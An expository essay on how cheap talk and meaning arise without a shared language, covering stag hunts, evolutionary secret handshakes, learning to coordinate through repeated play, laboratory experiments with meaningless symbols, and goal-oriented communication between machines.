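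Feedback works because whether they met depends on how Susan's numbers match Roberto's. With two restaurants, one dinner is enough to learn this. If both chose their number 1 and missed each other, Susan's number 1 must be Roberto's number 2. From then on, he knows where to go when she says "I'm going to my number 1", a message he couldn't have used before that dinner. Learning takes longer with more options. Treutlein and colleagues describe earlier work in which agents choose at random until they match, and other work in which they learn to interpret each other's messages.

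Even after feedback, players can face a tie between equally good rules. Suppose Susan and Roberto have met by luck at one of two restaurants. They are guaranteed to meet again if both go back, but also if both switch. Neither rule mentions a private name, and the payoffs favour neither. Treutlein and colleagues proved that the best plans available without labels can be incompatible with one another, in which case the players need a rule for breaking the tie. They add that research on zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid such arbitrary rules. People in Susan and Roberto's position would probably go back without thinking about it, following the kind of precedent Lewis described.

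Channels have built-in differences too. Anyone who can hear can tell speech from silence, or a long sound from a short one. By themselves these differences don't affect the proof, which already allowed the players to use all of English. They help only if the actions differ in a corresponding way and the players find the same resemblance natural. If one restaurant is close by and the other is far off, a short sound suggests the close one. In Lewis's example, an empty belfry suits "the soldiers are staying put" better than it suits an attack, but one lantern doesn't suit an attack by land any better than an attack by sea.

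### The stag hunt again

Artemis and Calliope don't need names for their actions, because "the one that pays 9 if we both do it" picks out hunting stag for both of them. The 1/n limit therefore doesn't apply. They can coordinate on stag in silence if each is at least 7/8 sure the other will hunt it. But they lack evidence of each other's intentions, and a sound with no agreed meaning doesn't provide any.

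Suppose Artemis can make two sounds and honestly uses one when she plans to hunt stag and the other when she plans to hunt rabbits. Calliope doesn't know which is which and thinks the two codes equally likely. As far as she can tell, Artemis is equally likely to make a given sound whichever animal she plans to hunt, so Calliope learns no more from it than she would from babbling.

More talk doesn't help if Calliope thinks each code Artemis might be using is just as likely as the same code with stag and rabbits swapped. A rabbit hunter would say under the swapped code whatever a stag hunter would say under the original. When Calliope averages over all the codes, a stag hunter is as likely as a rabbit hunter to produce any given conversation, so hearing it doesn't change her belief about which one Artemis is.

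A difference between the available signals can upset this balance. Suppose that Artemis can shout or stay silent, and Calliope thinks that someone going after rabbits alone would have little reason to shout. Let c be her confidence that a shout means stag and silence means rabbits, instead of the reverse. If she starts at even odds and trusts Artemis completely, a shout raises her belief in stag to exactly c, so she must be 87.5 per cent sure of the code to hunt stag. If she was already 80 per cent confident that Artemis would hunt stag, she needs to be only about 64 per cent sure of the code.

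But once shouting persuades partners to hunt stag, rabbit hunters have a reason to shout as well, and the code runs into Aumann's objection.

Lewis's theory helps explain why this code is less secure than one for restaurants. He defines a convention as an equilibrium in which nobody would be better off if any one person, themselves or someone else, had acted differently. In the stag hunt he takes from Rousseau, rabbits are worth the same whatever the others do, and he counts both hunting stag and hunting rabbits as possible conventions. With Aumann's payoffs, two rabbit hunters would each gain if the other switched to stag, so hunting rabbits cannot be a convention under his definition.

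A similar problem affects honest signalling. Lewis later based the meaning of language on a convention of truthfulness and trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that other people's truthfulness gives a speaker who wants to deceive them no reason to be honest. Unlike drivers, who almost all want to avoid a collision, many speakers want to mislead someone. Susan and Roberto would keep using a code once they had one, but a code between Artemis and Calliope would last only while rabbit hunters were rare or unwilling to lie.

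## Does evolution give costless messages a meaning and select the efficient outcome?

Lewis's players build a convention by noticing what worked last time and expecting each other to notice it too. Evolutionary game theory assumes only that each player follows a fixed rule and that rules with higher payoffs become more common, either because their followers have more offspring or because other people copy successful players. If a sound becomes associated with stag hunting in such a population, it can do so without anyone agreeing on its meaning.

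In the usual model, random pairs from a large population repeatedly play the same game. Both players send a message at the same time before acting. A rule specifies which message to send and what to do after each message the partner might send. Maynard Smith and Price brought the main test of such rules, evolutionary stability, into wide use in 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*. A rule is evolutionarily stable if, when everyone follows it, a few newcomers with any other rule would earn less than the incumbents. The newcomers would fade away, as Skyrms explains in *Signals*. A rule is neutrally stable if a few newcomers might do as well as the incumbents but never better.

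With cheap talk, neutral stability is often the most a rule can achieve. If a newcomer differs from the incumbents only in how she would answer a message that nobody sends, she earns the same payoff as they do, so selection does not remove her.

### The secret handshake

Suppose everyone in Aumann's stag hunt hunts rabbits and earns 7. A few newcomers who always hunted stag would die out, because hunting stag earns more than hunting rabbits only when more than 7/8 of partners also hunt stag.

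*Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) adds a costless signal for the newcomers. Suppose they whistle, which nobody did before. A newcomer hunts stag if her partner whistles too, and otherwise hunts rabbits. She earns 7 with an incumbent and 9 with another newcomer, so if newcomers are a fraction ε of the population, her average is 7 + 2ε, or 7.02 when they are 1 per cent. The incumbents earn 7 with everyone. Newcomers therefore earn more however few they are, and they spread until everyone whistles and hunts stag.

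The whistle now has a meaning, since anyone in the population who hears it can predict what the whistler will do. A clap would have worked just as well. A newcomer doesn't have to work out what the whistle stands for, as Roberto did with Susan's sounds, because she acquires the habit of whistling together with the habit of answering whistles. Banerjee and Weibull (2000), in *Neutrally Stable Outcomes in Cheap-Talk Coordination Games*, suggest that feathers or clothes could also serve as signals.

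Evolution can also give meaning to messages about facts, like the sexton's lanterns. Skyrms reports that in a simple signalling game with equally likely states, all equilibria except the working codes are unstable. But if one state is much more likely than the others, a population may get stuck ignoring the signals. If the British had stayed put on 99 nights out of 100, Paul Revere could have gone home every night and been right 99 per cent of the time, so a code could have added very little.

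### Imitators

The counterpart to Aumann's liar here is an imitator who whistles and then hunts rabbits. Each cell in the table gives the payoff to the player named on the left.

| | With an incumbent | With a handshaker | With an imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Handshaker | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Imitator | 7 | 8 | 7 |

If handshakers are a share h of the population and imitators a share m, handshakers earn h − 7m more than imitators. Handshakers therefore do better only while they make up more than 7/8 of all whistlers, the same level of confidence that Calliope needed in Artemis's promise. They meet this condition if they are the only ones who whistle at first. Once everyone is a handshaker, a lone imitator earns 8 while the others earn 9. Imitators who arrived when there were only a handful of handshakers could make the whistle unreliable, but other newcomers could then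 use a clap instead.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, imitators eventually displace the handshakers. In the version with the joint enterprise, two hard workers earn 7 each and two slackers earn 6 each, while a slacker with a hard-working partner earns 8 and the partner earns 5. Handshakers who work hard only with other whistlers earn 6 with ordinary slackers and 7 with each other, so they spread at first. But an imitator who whistles and slacks earns 8 with a handshaker, while another handshaker would earn 7. With another imitator he earns 6, while a handshaker would earn 5. Imitators therefore gain on handshakers whatever the mix, and in the end only slackers whistle. Robson concluded that a signal can raise cooperation in a one-shot dilemma temporarily but not permanently. When the players repeat the dilemma, which can turn it into a stag hunt, he thought the handshake made cooperation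 ultimately inevitable.

Even in the one-shot dilemma, cooperation can return whenever a new signal appears. In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya studied handshakes that reduce the sender's payoff. They show in the published version that players cooperate for a positive fraction of the time even as new rules become extremely rare.

Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulated both games with 1,800 agents and 100 signals that had no initial meaning. In the stag hunt, almost all agents came to cooperate and settled on a few low-cost signals. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most common outcome was that one agent cooperated and the other defected, and the popular signals kept changing as exploiters adapted to them.

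The stag hunt result is weaker evidence than it looks. Two stag hunters earned 5 each and two rabbit hunters earned 1 each. When one hunted stag and the other rabbit, the stag hunter earned 0 and the rabbit hunter 3. With these payoffs, hunting stag is the better choice whenever the partner is more than one-third likely to hunt stag too, so a population that began by choosing at random would move towards stag without any signals. The signals also cost up to 0.5 each, so they weren't cheap talk.

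### When the incumbents react

Robson assumed that the incumbents don't react to the new signal. This assumption matters little in Aumann's game, because the worst the incumbents can do to a whistler is hunt rabbits, and she then still earns 7, the same as they do.

In other games they can do more harm. Kim and Sobel (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication*, use a game in which two players each earn 2 if they match on a good action, 1 if they match on a bad one, and nothing if they fail to match. Suppose the incumbents all choose the bad action with each other, but a third of them answer an unfamiliar message with the good action. A newcomer who sends that message then earns 2/3 on average with an incumbent, whichever action she takes. Newcomers who coordinate on the good action with each other would do better than the incumbents only if they made up more than a fifth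 of the population.

Wärneryd (1991) avoided this problem by considering only populations in which everyone follows the same rule without randomising. Everyone then sends the same message, so a second message is always unused, and the incumbents would all reply to it with the same action. In simple two-action coordination games, such a rule is neutrally stable only if it achieves the best payoff.

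Kim and Sobel allow a mixture of rules and rely on drift instead. Their population is finite, and each player is assigned one of two roles, such as buyer or seller. From time to time, a single player may switch to any rule that does at least as well as her current one. Suppose everyone sends the same message and takes the bad action. Since nobody sends any other message, how a player would answer one doesn't affect her earnings. Players in the second role can therefore switch, one by one, to rules that answer a particular unused message with the good action. Once they all have, a player in the first role can send that message, take the good action and earn 2 instead of 1. The others in the first role then do the same. Once every pair earns 2, no switch can raise anyone's earnings, and the process stops there.

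Unlike Robson's newcomers, the first player to send the new message doesn't need to meet another newcomer, because the incumbents have already drifted into responding to it correctly. Kim and Sobel prove that with at least two messages, every game in which one outcome is best for both players ends in that outcome. Aumann's stag hunt is such a game. Liars can enter along the way, since a player who sends the new message and then hunts rabbits earns 8 instead of 7, but their partners earn 0 and change their response. Everyone hunting stag is the only state in which nobody can gain by switching.

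Because of the same freedom to drift, the theory predicts very little about other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, one side of the population may drift into answering an unused message with cooperation. The other side then exploits that cooperation, the first side stops cooperating, and the cycle can start again. Kim and Sobel show that every efficient payoff recurs infinitely often in such games, but they can't say how much time the players spend at those payoffs.

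### When every message is in use

A handshake needs a message that the incumbents don't use. Suppose there are only two sounds, a whistle and a clap, and people make them at random and hunt rabbits whatever they hear. Newcomers can't recognise each other, because the incumbents make both sounds too. Banerjee and Weibull show that this babbling is neutrally stable. But both sounds earn 7, so nothing stops the mix from drifting until one sound disappears and newcomers can use it as a handshake.

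Another arrangement is much harder to dislodge. Suppose half the population whistles and half claps, and two players hunt stag if they made different sounds and rabbits if they made the same one. They earn 9 half the time and 7 half the time, for an average of 8. If the share of whistlers rises to 60 per cent, whistlers meet each other more often and earn 7.8 on average, while clappers earn 8.2, so the share falls back. A newcomer can't gain by acting differently, because the usual action is the best reply to what the partner will do. Schlag (1994), in *When Does Evolution Lead to Efficiency in Communication Games?*, calls this "lock in". The two sounds carry information only in combination, since a clap means stag to a whistler and rabbits to a clapper.

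Banerjee and Weibull worked out every payoff that a neutrally stable rule can produce in a two-action coordination game. In Aumann's game with two messages, these payoffs are 7, 8 and 9. If the population uses n messages equally often and hunts rabbits only when both players send the same one, the average payoff is 9 − 2/n. This is 8.8 with ten messages and 8.98 with 100. A large vocabulary therefore makes the loss very small, though such a population never quite reaches the efficient outcome.

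Lock-in depends on everyone belonging to a single population. If players have separate roles, as in Kim and Sobel's model, those in the first role can drift into whistling all the time without losing anything, because half their partners still clap. Players in the second role then earn 9 by clapping and 7 by whistling, so they all come to clap and every pair hunts stag. Within a single population this drift corrects itself, because each new whistler makes whistling less profitable. Schlag proves that with two large populations, evolution selects the efficient outcome whenever both sides rank the same outcome first, and that otherwise no outcome is stable. Matsui (1991) had reached a similar conclusion for two-action games of this kind, using a model in which players switch to the best reply to current behaviour.

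With three or more actions, a stable outcome can fall well short of the best payoff however many messages there are. Schlag (1993), in *Cheap Talk and Evolutionary Dynamics*, found that with a large vocabulary some stable outcome always comes close to the best payoff, but that every stable outcome is guaranteed to do so only when players have at most two actions. Suppose matching on A pays 3, matching on B pays 2, matching on C pays 1, and failing to match pays nothing. A population can send all its messages equally often and choose C when the messages match and B when they don't. The average payoff then approaches 2 as the vocabulary grows, and nobody chooses A.

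Some inefficient arrangements persist because players would punish anyone who sent an unused message. If a population earns 8 with its whistles and claps, it can answer a shout by hunting rabbits, which leaves the shouter at most 7. But since nobody shouts, nobody gains by maintaining this response. Banerjee and Weibull expect drift to eliminate it in the very long run, after which shouters can earn 9. They argue that the medium run may matter more in many economic applications, and neutral stability describes that period better.

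Hurkens and Schlag (1999), in *Communication, Coordination, and Efficiency in Evolutionary One-Population Models*, found that letting players commit to not taking part in the communication stage is another way to rule out inefficient outcomes within a single population. A player who does so sends nothing and doesn't learn whether the partner has sent anything.

### A slight preference for honesty

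Demichelis and Weibull (2008), in *Language, meaning and games*, asked what happens if players already share a language and slightly prefer to tell the truth. Their players always choose the higher payoff, but when two rules give the same payoff, they prefer the more honest one. The language must include a message for each action, such as "I'll hunt stag" and "I'll hunt rabbits", and a message that commits the speaker to nothing.

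This slight preference prevents lock-in. Suppose all three messages were in use. They must all earn the same payoff, and "I promise nothing" can't be a lie, so nobody would send a message that sometimes turned out to be false. A player who had said "stag" would then hunt stag even after hearing "rabbits" from her partner, and would earn 0 when she could have had 7. No equilibrium includes that mistake, so at least one message must be unused. Drift and the handshake then lead the population to the efficient outcome. Demichelis and Weibull prove that this outcome is the only stable one in symmetric coordination games that have a single best equilibrium, including Aumann's.

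Lo's approach, which also assumes a shared language, rules out no outcome of such a game. Demichelis and Weibull narrow the possible outcomes by adding the preference for honesty and a population in which better rules can spread.

The players can all end up lying. In one equilibrium, everyone says "rabbits", hunts stag on hearing "rabbits", and hunts rabbits on hearing anything else, so they all hunt stag and earn 9. A player who said "stag" instead would earn at most 7, because her partner would hunt rabbits.

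Demichelis and Weibull also show why newcomers do better when both players can speak. In their example, one equilibrium gives the speaker a payoff of 3 and the listener 1, while another gives them 2 and 6. Players take each role half the time, so they would average 2 in the first equilibrium and 4 in the second. Evolution nevertheless selects the first, which the speaker prefers. Newcomers who wanted to move to the second could announce themselves when speaking, but they couldn't tell whether the listener was a newcomer too. This problem doesn't arise in the stag hunt, where the speaker prefers the efficient outcome.

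Heller (2014) replied in a comment, also titled *Language, Meaning, and Games*, that the result comes from a discontinuity in these preferences and not from small lying costs as such. Demichelis and Weibull's players consider honesty only when payoffs are exactly equal. Heller instead subtracted a small cost from the payoff for each lie, which a slightly higher payoff could offset.

He returned to the game with A, B and C, in which players choose C after matching messages and B after different ones. If there are four messages and each lie lowers the liar's payoff by 0.02, Heller's formulas give approximately these results.

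| Message | How often players send it | Payoff before lying costs | Average lying cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I promise nothing" | 26% | 1.740 | 0 | 1.74 |
| "I'll choose A" | 24% | 1.760 | 0.020 | 1.74 |
| "I'll choose B" | 25.5% | 1.745 | 0.005 | 1.74 |
| "I'll choose C" | 24.5% | 1.755 | 0.015 | 1.74 |

"I'll choose A" is always a lie, so players send it a little less often. Its senders therefore meet each other and choose C less often, which raises their payoff by exactly enough to cover the cost of lying. All four messages stay in use, the arrangement is evolutionarily stable, and players still earn far less than 3.

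Heller also showed that honesty isn't needed for the original result. Suppose one of two messages is slightly harder to pronounce, and players avoid it only when payoffs are exactly equal. The two messages can't both stay in use, so again only efficient outcomes are stable. Payoffs in evolutionary models usually stand for reproductive success, and Heller argues that small gains of one kind should therefore be able to offset small losses of another.

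This is a convincing objection to the general theorem, but it matters less for the stag hunt. With only two actions and n messages, the inefficient arrangement that survives small lying costs yields close to 9 − 2/n, so hunters with 100 messages would lose about 0.02 per hunt. Larger lying costs might also have a different effect. In *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, Heller and Sturrock (2017) modelled partners who promise each other effort on a joint project, and found that evolution tends to favour people who suffer a moderate psychological cost when they break their word. That could explain why people care about honesty, though such promises already require a language.

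### Two strangers and a single hunt

Evolution starts slowly even in a population. Among 1,000 rabbit hunters, the first handshaker has nobody to recognise and earns 7 like everyone else. If a second one appears by chance, each meets the other in one hunt out of 999 and gains about 0.002 per hunt on average. Kim and Sobel can't say how long their process takes, and they warn that a population could stay at an inefficient outcome for a long time.

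A better rule can't spread between Artemis and Calliope because they have only one hunt and there is nobody else to copy it. Calliope has no inherited habit of answering a whistle by hunting stag. A whistle stood out among the rabbit hunters because none of them whistled. Artemis and Calliope are strangers who have never talked, so every sound is unused and none marks a departure from habit.

Artemis and Calliope would be better equipped if each came from a population that had already evolved a handshake, but nothing makes two populations settle on the same sound. If Artemis's people whistle, Calliope's people clap, and both hunt rabbits on hearing anything else, each earns 7, the same as if they had made no sound. The outcome is worse for Artemis if Calliope's people happen to whistle before hunting rabbits. Artemis would then mistake the whistle for her own people's handshake and hunt stag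 alone, earning nothing while Calliope earned 8.

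## Can two strangers build a code by trial and error?

Evolution can give a sound meaning over many generations of players. Suppose instead that just two players, Susan and Roberto, plan to have dinner together every week. Talk can't improve their 1/n chance of meeting on the first evening, but by the second they have a result to learn from.

### Turning a lucky match into a precedent

*Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) works out how two players with identical preferences should play a repeated coordination game when they can't talk and have no common names for their actions. After each round, each player sees what the other did.

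With two restaurants, their best plan is to choose at random until they meet, and then keep going back to the same place. Until then, they have a 1/2 chance of meeting each week. If F is the average number of failures before they meet, then F = 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 + F), which gives F = 1. They miss one dinner together on average, though one pair in eight will miss each other in all of the first three weeks.

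Susan and Roberto can't use a missed dinner to coordinate the next one because nothing marks either of them as the one who should switch restaurants. They would meet if only one of them switched, but if both switch or both go back to the same place, they miss each other again.

Coordinating is easier with three restaurants than with two. The pair's chance of meeting on the first evening falls to 1/3, but if they miss each other, exactly one restaurant is left that neither visited, and both can go there the following week. They fail at most once, and 2/3 of a time on average. With two restaurants, a pair who can talk also fail at most once, because a missed dinner shows them how their lists correspond.

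Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, argue that two players who have met at one of two restaurants still need a prior convention to break the tie between going back and switching together. The same problem arises with four restaurants and with six or more. Goyal and Janssen accept that the three-restaurant plan is unique, so two rational players who each look for the best joint plan will find the same one.

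Goyal and Janssen similarly argue that rational people can fail to learn to coordinate from experience. Suppose Susan is convinced that Roberto will sooner or later move to the first restaurant for good, and that in any week when he hasn't yet moved, there is a 2/3 chance that he will. After he has gone to the second restaurant fifty weeks in a row, she still believes there is a 2/3 chance that he will move tonight, so she goes to the first and misses him again. She updates her beliefs correctly every week, but she started by ruling out the possibility that he would always go to the second. Few people hold beliefs like these, but they are consistent with rationality.

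People also find the best plans hard to follow. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* found evidence of optimal learning when the experimenters limited the mental effort required and the information available. Irrelevant information and more complex tasks hindered it, and some players failed to use the best plan even when there was only one.

### What a known structure adds

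Suppose ten restaurants line a street and Susan can whistle at ten pitches. She could assign a whistle to each restaurant in 3,628,800 ways. But if she and Roberto both assume that the pitch rises steadily along the street, in one direction or the other, only two codes remain. Roberto then has an even chance of finding her on the first evening. Either way, he learns which code she is using, and so what the other nine whistles mean.

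Blume (1998) set out to explain this kind of effect in *Coordination and Learning with a Partial Language*. Any language is incomplete in a changing world, so people often have to say new things about new circumstances. Blume shows how they can do so by relying on a structure that is common knowledge, even if they have no common language at the start. The whistles are an example, since at first Roberto can't tell which end of the street a high note stands for.

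The reduction in possible codes is large, but it depends on common knowledge that pitch corresponds to position along the street. People might get this knowledge from shared habits of perception, as they do with salience. Two strangers who perceived sounds differently would still have all 3,628,800 codes to consider.

### Learning by habit

Players can also build a code without reasoning about it. *How signaling conventions are established* (2021) describes a model of trial-and-error learning with urns and balls. In a two-route version of Lewis's example, the sexton sees whether the British are coming by land or by sea and hangs one lantern or two. He has an urn for each route, and each urn starts with one ball for each signal. Paul Revere has an urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball for each route. Each man draws a ball from the urn that matches what he sees and does what the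 ball indicates. When Revere gets the route right, each man adds another ball of the kind he drew to the urn he drew from.

Suppose the British come by land, the sexton hangs one lantern and Revere guesses land. The next time they come by land, the sexton will hang one lantern with probability 2/3, and if he does, Revere will guess land with probability 2/3. If the sexton hangs two lanterns, Revere will be right half the time. The chance of success is therefore 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 61 per cent. But if they come by sea, Revere is now more likely to misread a single lantern, and the chance of success falls to about 42 per cent. After one success, the average chance over the two routes has risen from 50 per cent to just over 51.

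A pair who could reason about the code would learn far more from the same evening. If the sexton always uses the same code, and one lantern meant land, two must mean sea. The model therefore gives a slow benchmark to compare with the fast one, and people in experiments have mostly learned at speeds between the two.

### People with meaningless symbols

Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, review an experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle in which groups of twelve people had to give meaning to the letters A and B. Six were senders and six receivers throughout, and they changed partners at random over 20 rounds. In each round the sender saw which of two equally likely situations had arisen and sent one of the letters. If the receiver then took the action that suited the situation, each had a 70 per cent chance of winning a dollar. Otherwise they won nothing.

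Before each round, everyone saw which situations the senders had faced in earlier rounds and which letters they had sent. The letters gave only conflicting hints about their meaning. The letter A might naturally stand for the first situation or the first action, but the first situation called for the second action.

| Round | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful communication | 48% | 65% | 74% | 88% | 95% |

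These are averages over 15 groups, 11 of which communicated perfectly in the last round. In three other groups, the experimenters removed even the conflicting hints by giving each participant a private version of the symbols. These groups also began with no communication, and all three had a perfect code by round 20.

This is good evidence that people can create meanings from nothing when they want the same thing and can see what has happened before. But the participants were slow, even though the public record would have let them settle on a code almost at once. For instance, every sender could have used whichever letter had so far been more common in the first situation. When the experimenters withheld the record, communication by round 20 was much less successful.

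More practice can partly make up for the lack of a record of earlier exchanges. In an experiment by Bruner, O'Connor, Rubin and Huttegger, also in the review, people saw only the result of their own latest exchange. After 60 rounds with two equally likely situations, about 80 per cent of exchanges succeeded. When one situation was much more common than the other, four of eight sessions produced no full code. This fits the evolutionary result that a population may ignore signals that carry little information. With three situations, three messages and three actions, only three of ten sessions produced a full code.

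Selten and Warglien (2007), in *The emergence of simple languages in an experimental coordination game*, studied a problem closer to Susan and Roberto's, with 152 people in fixed, anonymous pairs rather than groups. Both partners saw the same geometric figures and privately gave each one a name made from a few permitted letters. In each round, the computer picked a figure and chose one partner as the sender. If both had given the figure the same name, each earned 10 units of the experiment's currency. After a failure, the receiver learned which figure it was, the sender learned the receiver's name for it, and both could revise their codes. The number of figures grew over the rounds.

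After 60 rounds, 28 of 57 pairs agreed on names for all the figures the computer had picked. Among pairs with fewer letters to choose from, only 5 of 19 did. Senders paid for each letter they used, so this wasn't strictly cheap talk, and pairs with cheaper codes did better.

Pairs also did better when one partner made most of the changes. If each adopts the other's name for a circle, they still disagree. Susan and Roberto have the same problem after a missed dinner, and a pair can avoid it if one leads and the other follows. Nobody assigned these roles, so they had to emerge during the experiment.

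Some pairs built compositional codes, in which each name combined a letter for the shape with a letter for the mark inside it. With three shapes, three marks and three colours, there are 27 possible figures, but someone who knows the order of the letters can learn all nine from three well-chosen examples. Learning 27 arbitrary names would take 26 examples, after which the last name could be worked out by elimination. When new figures appeared, all five pairs who already had a compositional code extended it, while none of the five with another kind of regular code extended theirs. In a later session, where 36 new figures each appeared once, only 5 of 17 pairs developed a compositional code. Those five pairs earned 635 units on average, and the rest averaged 211.

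Houser and Yang (2024), in *Learning language*, found that people learned a language faster when, in theory, fewer observations were enough to determine it. They tested this by changing the incentives in a coordination game so that different participants developed different languages. The working paper, *Learning Language* (2020), adds that people sometimes settled on less efficient languages that they could express with simple rules.

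In an earlier experiment with a similar method, *On Language and Meaning*, Houser and Yang (2018) asked pairs to name emojis with strings of fruit symbols, starting with two emojis and ending with twelve. After 60 rounds, 62 per cent of people in one treatment and 47 per cent in the other agreed with their partner on all twelve names. Everyone then played another 60 rounds with a new partner, and the figures rose to 79 and 72 per cent. People may have become better at building codes, or they may have come to the second partner with similar codes already in mind.

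Experience with one partner can also make it harder to coordinate with another. In a study by Weber and Camerer, described in a review by Blume and colleagues, pairs used ordinary language to identify pictures of offices as quickly as they could. Over 20 rounds, long descriptions shrank to a word or two, such as "PowerPoint" for a picture of people looking at charts. One pair called a picture "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like a professor who had taught them both. When the experimenters then merged two pairs, the newcomer didn't know who that was. The merged groups were slower than the original pairs had been, and although they improved over ten more rounds, they never regained the earlier speed. The pairs started with a shared language rather than meaningless symbols, but the study shows that a private code may be of little use to the next stranger.

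### A computer and an unfamiliar printer

Computer scientists have studied the same problem for machines. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) gives the example of a computer that has to print an image without being told which format the printer accepts. The computer can try one format after another and check what comes out.

Goldreich and colleagues turn this into a general theory. A user wants to achieve a goal with the help of a server, but doesn't know which of many possible servers it has. The server is "helpful" if at least one user strategy would achieve the goal with it. The model includes a hypothetical referee that determines whether the goal has been met. The user can't see the referee's verdict, so it needs its own way of telling whether it is making progress, which they call sensing.

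Sensing must satisfy two conditions. It must eventually raise an alarm if the user keeps failing, or the user might stay with a wrong interpretation forever. And some strategy must cause no more alarms after a settling-in period, or the user would abandon even the right one. If both conditions hold, the user can list every possible strategy and try them in order, moving to the next whenever there is an alarm. Goldreich and colleagues prove that this procedure works with any helpful server. They also prove that sensing is necessary when the user has a single task to finish, though not when the tasks go on forever.

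The drawback is that this can take many attempts. If the right strategy is the thousandth on the list, the user may have to try 999 wrong ones first. Each extra binary digit in the description of a strategy doubles the number of candidates, so the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the length of the description.

Goldreich and colleagues use passwords to show that no method can avoid this long search in general. Suppose a printer ignores every message that doesn't begin with a secret string of 20 binary digits. There are 1,048,576 such strings, and a failed attempt rules out only one. The user therefore needs more than half a million attempts to have an even chance of success, and a 21st digit doubles that number. Goldreich and colleagues offer their procedure as a proof of what is possible and don't recommend building it.

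In *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, Juba and Vempala looked for cases where trial and error involves fewer errors. In on-line learning, a program makes a series of predictions, finds out after each one whether it was right, and tries to make few mistakes overall. Juba and Vempala prove that, for goals that the user can test in a single round, finding an efficient general strategy is equivalent to on-line learning. For some simple classes of strategy, the number of errors grows only polynomially with the length of the strategy's description. They also show that richer feedback can make harder cases manageable.

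Susan's ten whistles show how much feedback matters. Suppose pitch no longer gives any clue, but she keeps to one code and teaches Roberto one whistle at a time.

| What Roberto learns from each attempt | Most failures before he knows the code |
|---|---|
| Only whether his whole code is right | 3,628,799 |
| Whether he went to the right restaurant for one whistle | 45 |
| Where Susan went after one whistle | 9 |

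In the second row, he can guess wrong at most nine times for the first whistle, eight for the second, and so on down to none for the last. In the third row, he needs at most one failure to learn a whistle. Selten and Warglien's participants had this richest kind of feedback, and about half the pairs with the larger choice of letters still failed. The table assumes that Susan never changes her code, but both partners in the experiment could change theirs at any time.

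A later survey, *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022), credits this line of work with laying the foundation for modern goal-oriented communication, but considers its practical guidance limited to very simple systems such as a server and a printer. It also notes that the theory assumes sufficiently helpful partners. In *Universal Semantic Communication II*, Juba and Sudan (2009) say that communication without a common language requires goals that are verifiable and compatible. Susan and Roberto's goals are compatible, but they can only verify whether they have met by going to dinner.

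### Practice before the dinner that matters

In some cases the check can happen within the conversation. Juba and Sudan's first paper was about a weak computer that needs a powerful one to solve a problem for it. The weak computer can't find the answer itself, but for a large class of problems it can expose wrong answers by questioning the powerful one. It can therefore try interpretations until one produces an answer that passes this test. This works because the goal is to obtain information that the weak computer can test. Roberto, however, can't use questions to test which restaurant Susan's whistle refers to before he sets out.

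Susan and Roberto could learn a code through practice, though, by spending a few lunchtimes whistling and walking to restaurants before an important dinner. Goldreich and colleagues recommend this kind of "exploration", in which a user tries out a strategy on small cases that don't matter in themselves. Her whistle on the evening of the dinner would then be ordinary cheap talk in a shared language. But they would have built that language by acting and seeing the results, so the talk that created it would not have been purely pre-play. The experiments with meaningless symbols also relied on feedback, since participants could see the result of each exchange before the next one.

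Artemis and Calliope have more to lose from practice. Suppose they have been hunting rabbits together and earning 7 each. To show Calliope what a whistle means, Artemis whistles and hunts stag alone, which earns her nothing that day. If Calliope understands and joins her from then on, Artemis earns 9 instead of 7 on each later hunt, so after four joint hunts she has gained more than she lost by demonstrating.

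The demonstration is more convincing than the whistle because it requires a sacrifice. A hunter who only wanted to lure Calliope into hunting stag would give up 7 to teach her the signal and then gain 1 each time the trick worked. She would have to fool Calliope more than seven times to come out ahead, and Calliope would see the result of every hunt. Artemis's sacrifice and the prospect of many more hunts therefore provide evidence that a message requiring no sacrifice couldn't. If there will be only one hunt, Artemis has no reason to give up 7 to teach a signal that Calliope will never be able to use.

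## What if the language is only partly shared?

The hunters and diners so far have shared either a whole language or none of it, but most strangers share part of one. *Language Barriers* (Blume and Board, 2009) quotes a complaint from a white paper on the American electricity grid that people use words such as "benefits" "in radically different ways". People who misunderstand each other like this share nearly all their English, but they don't know exactly which parts.

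### Who knows which words

A speaker's language type is the set of messages she can send, and a listener's is the set he can tell apart. Either type may be private information.

Blume and Board illustrate a partly shared language with a customer in a hardware store who wants the clerk to fetch a saw from the back. She certainly knows the phrase "I am looking for a saw", and she may also know "I am looking for a bow saw". If the clerk can't tell whether she knows the longer phrase, he faces first-order uncertainty about her language. When she asks for "a saw", she may want any saw, or she may lack the words for the one she wants.

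Suppose she used the longer phrase on an earlier visit and the clerk remembers it. Both now know which phrases she has, so they have first-order knowledge of her language. But she may not know that he remembers. In that case they lack second-order knowledge, which requires both to know that they have first-order knowledge. If she does know, he may still be unsure that she does, unless she greets him like someone she has met before. Each acknowledgement like this can add one more order of knowledge, but no finite number produces common knowledge. Blume and Board took this structure from Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, in which two computers automatically confirm each message, and each confirmation, until the network loses one.

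### A meaning that stays slightly off

Suppose Susan is at a random point on a street one kilometre long, and Roberto wants to get as close to her as he can. Each loses the square of the distance between them. If both know that she can say "west" and "east", she should say "west" in the western half and "east" in the eastern half. Roberto then goes to the point 0.25 km or 0.75 km from the western end.

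Now suppose Roberto thinks there is an even chance that "west" is the only word Susan has. In Blume and Board's (2009) equilibrium, he goes to 0.43 when he hears it, a compromise between 0.5, where he would go if he knew she had one word, and 0.31, where he would go if he knew she had two. Because "west" now brings him closer to the middle, Susan uses it for every point up to 0.62 if she has both words.

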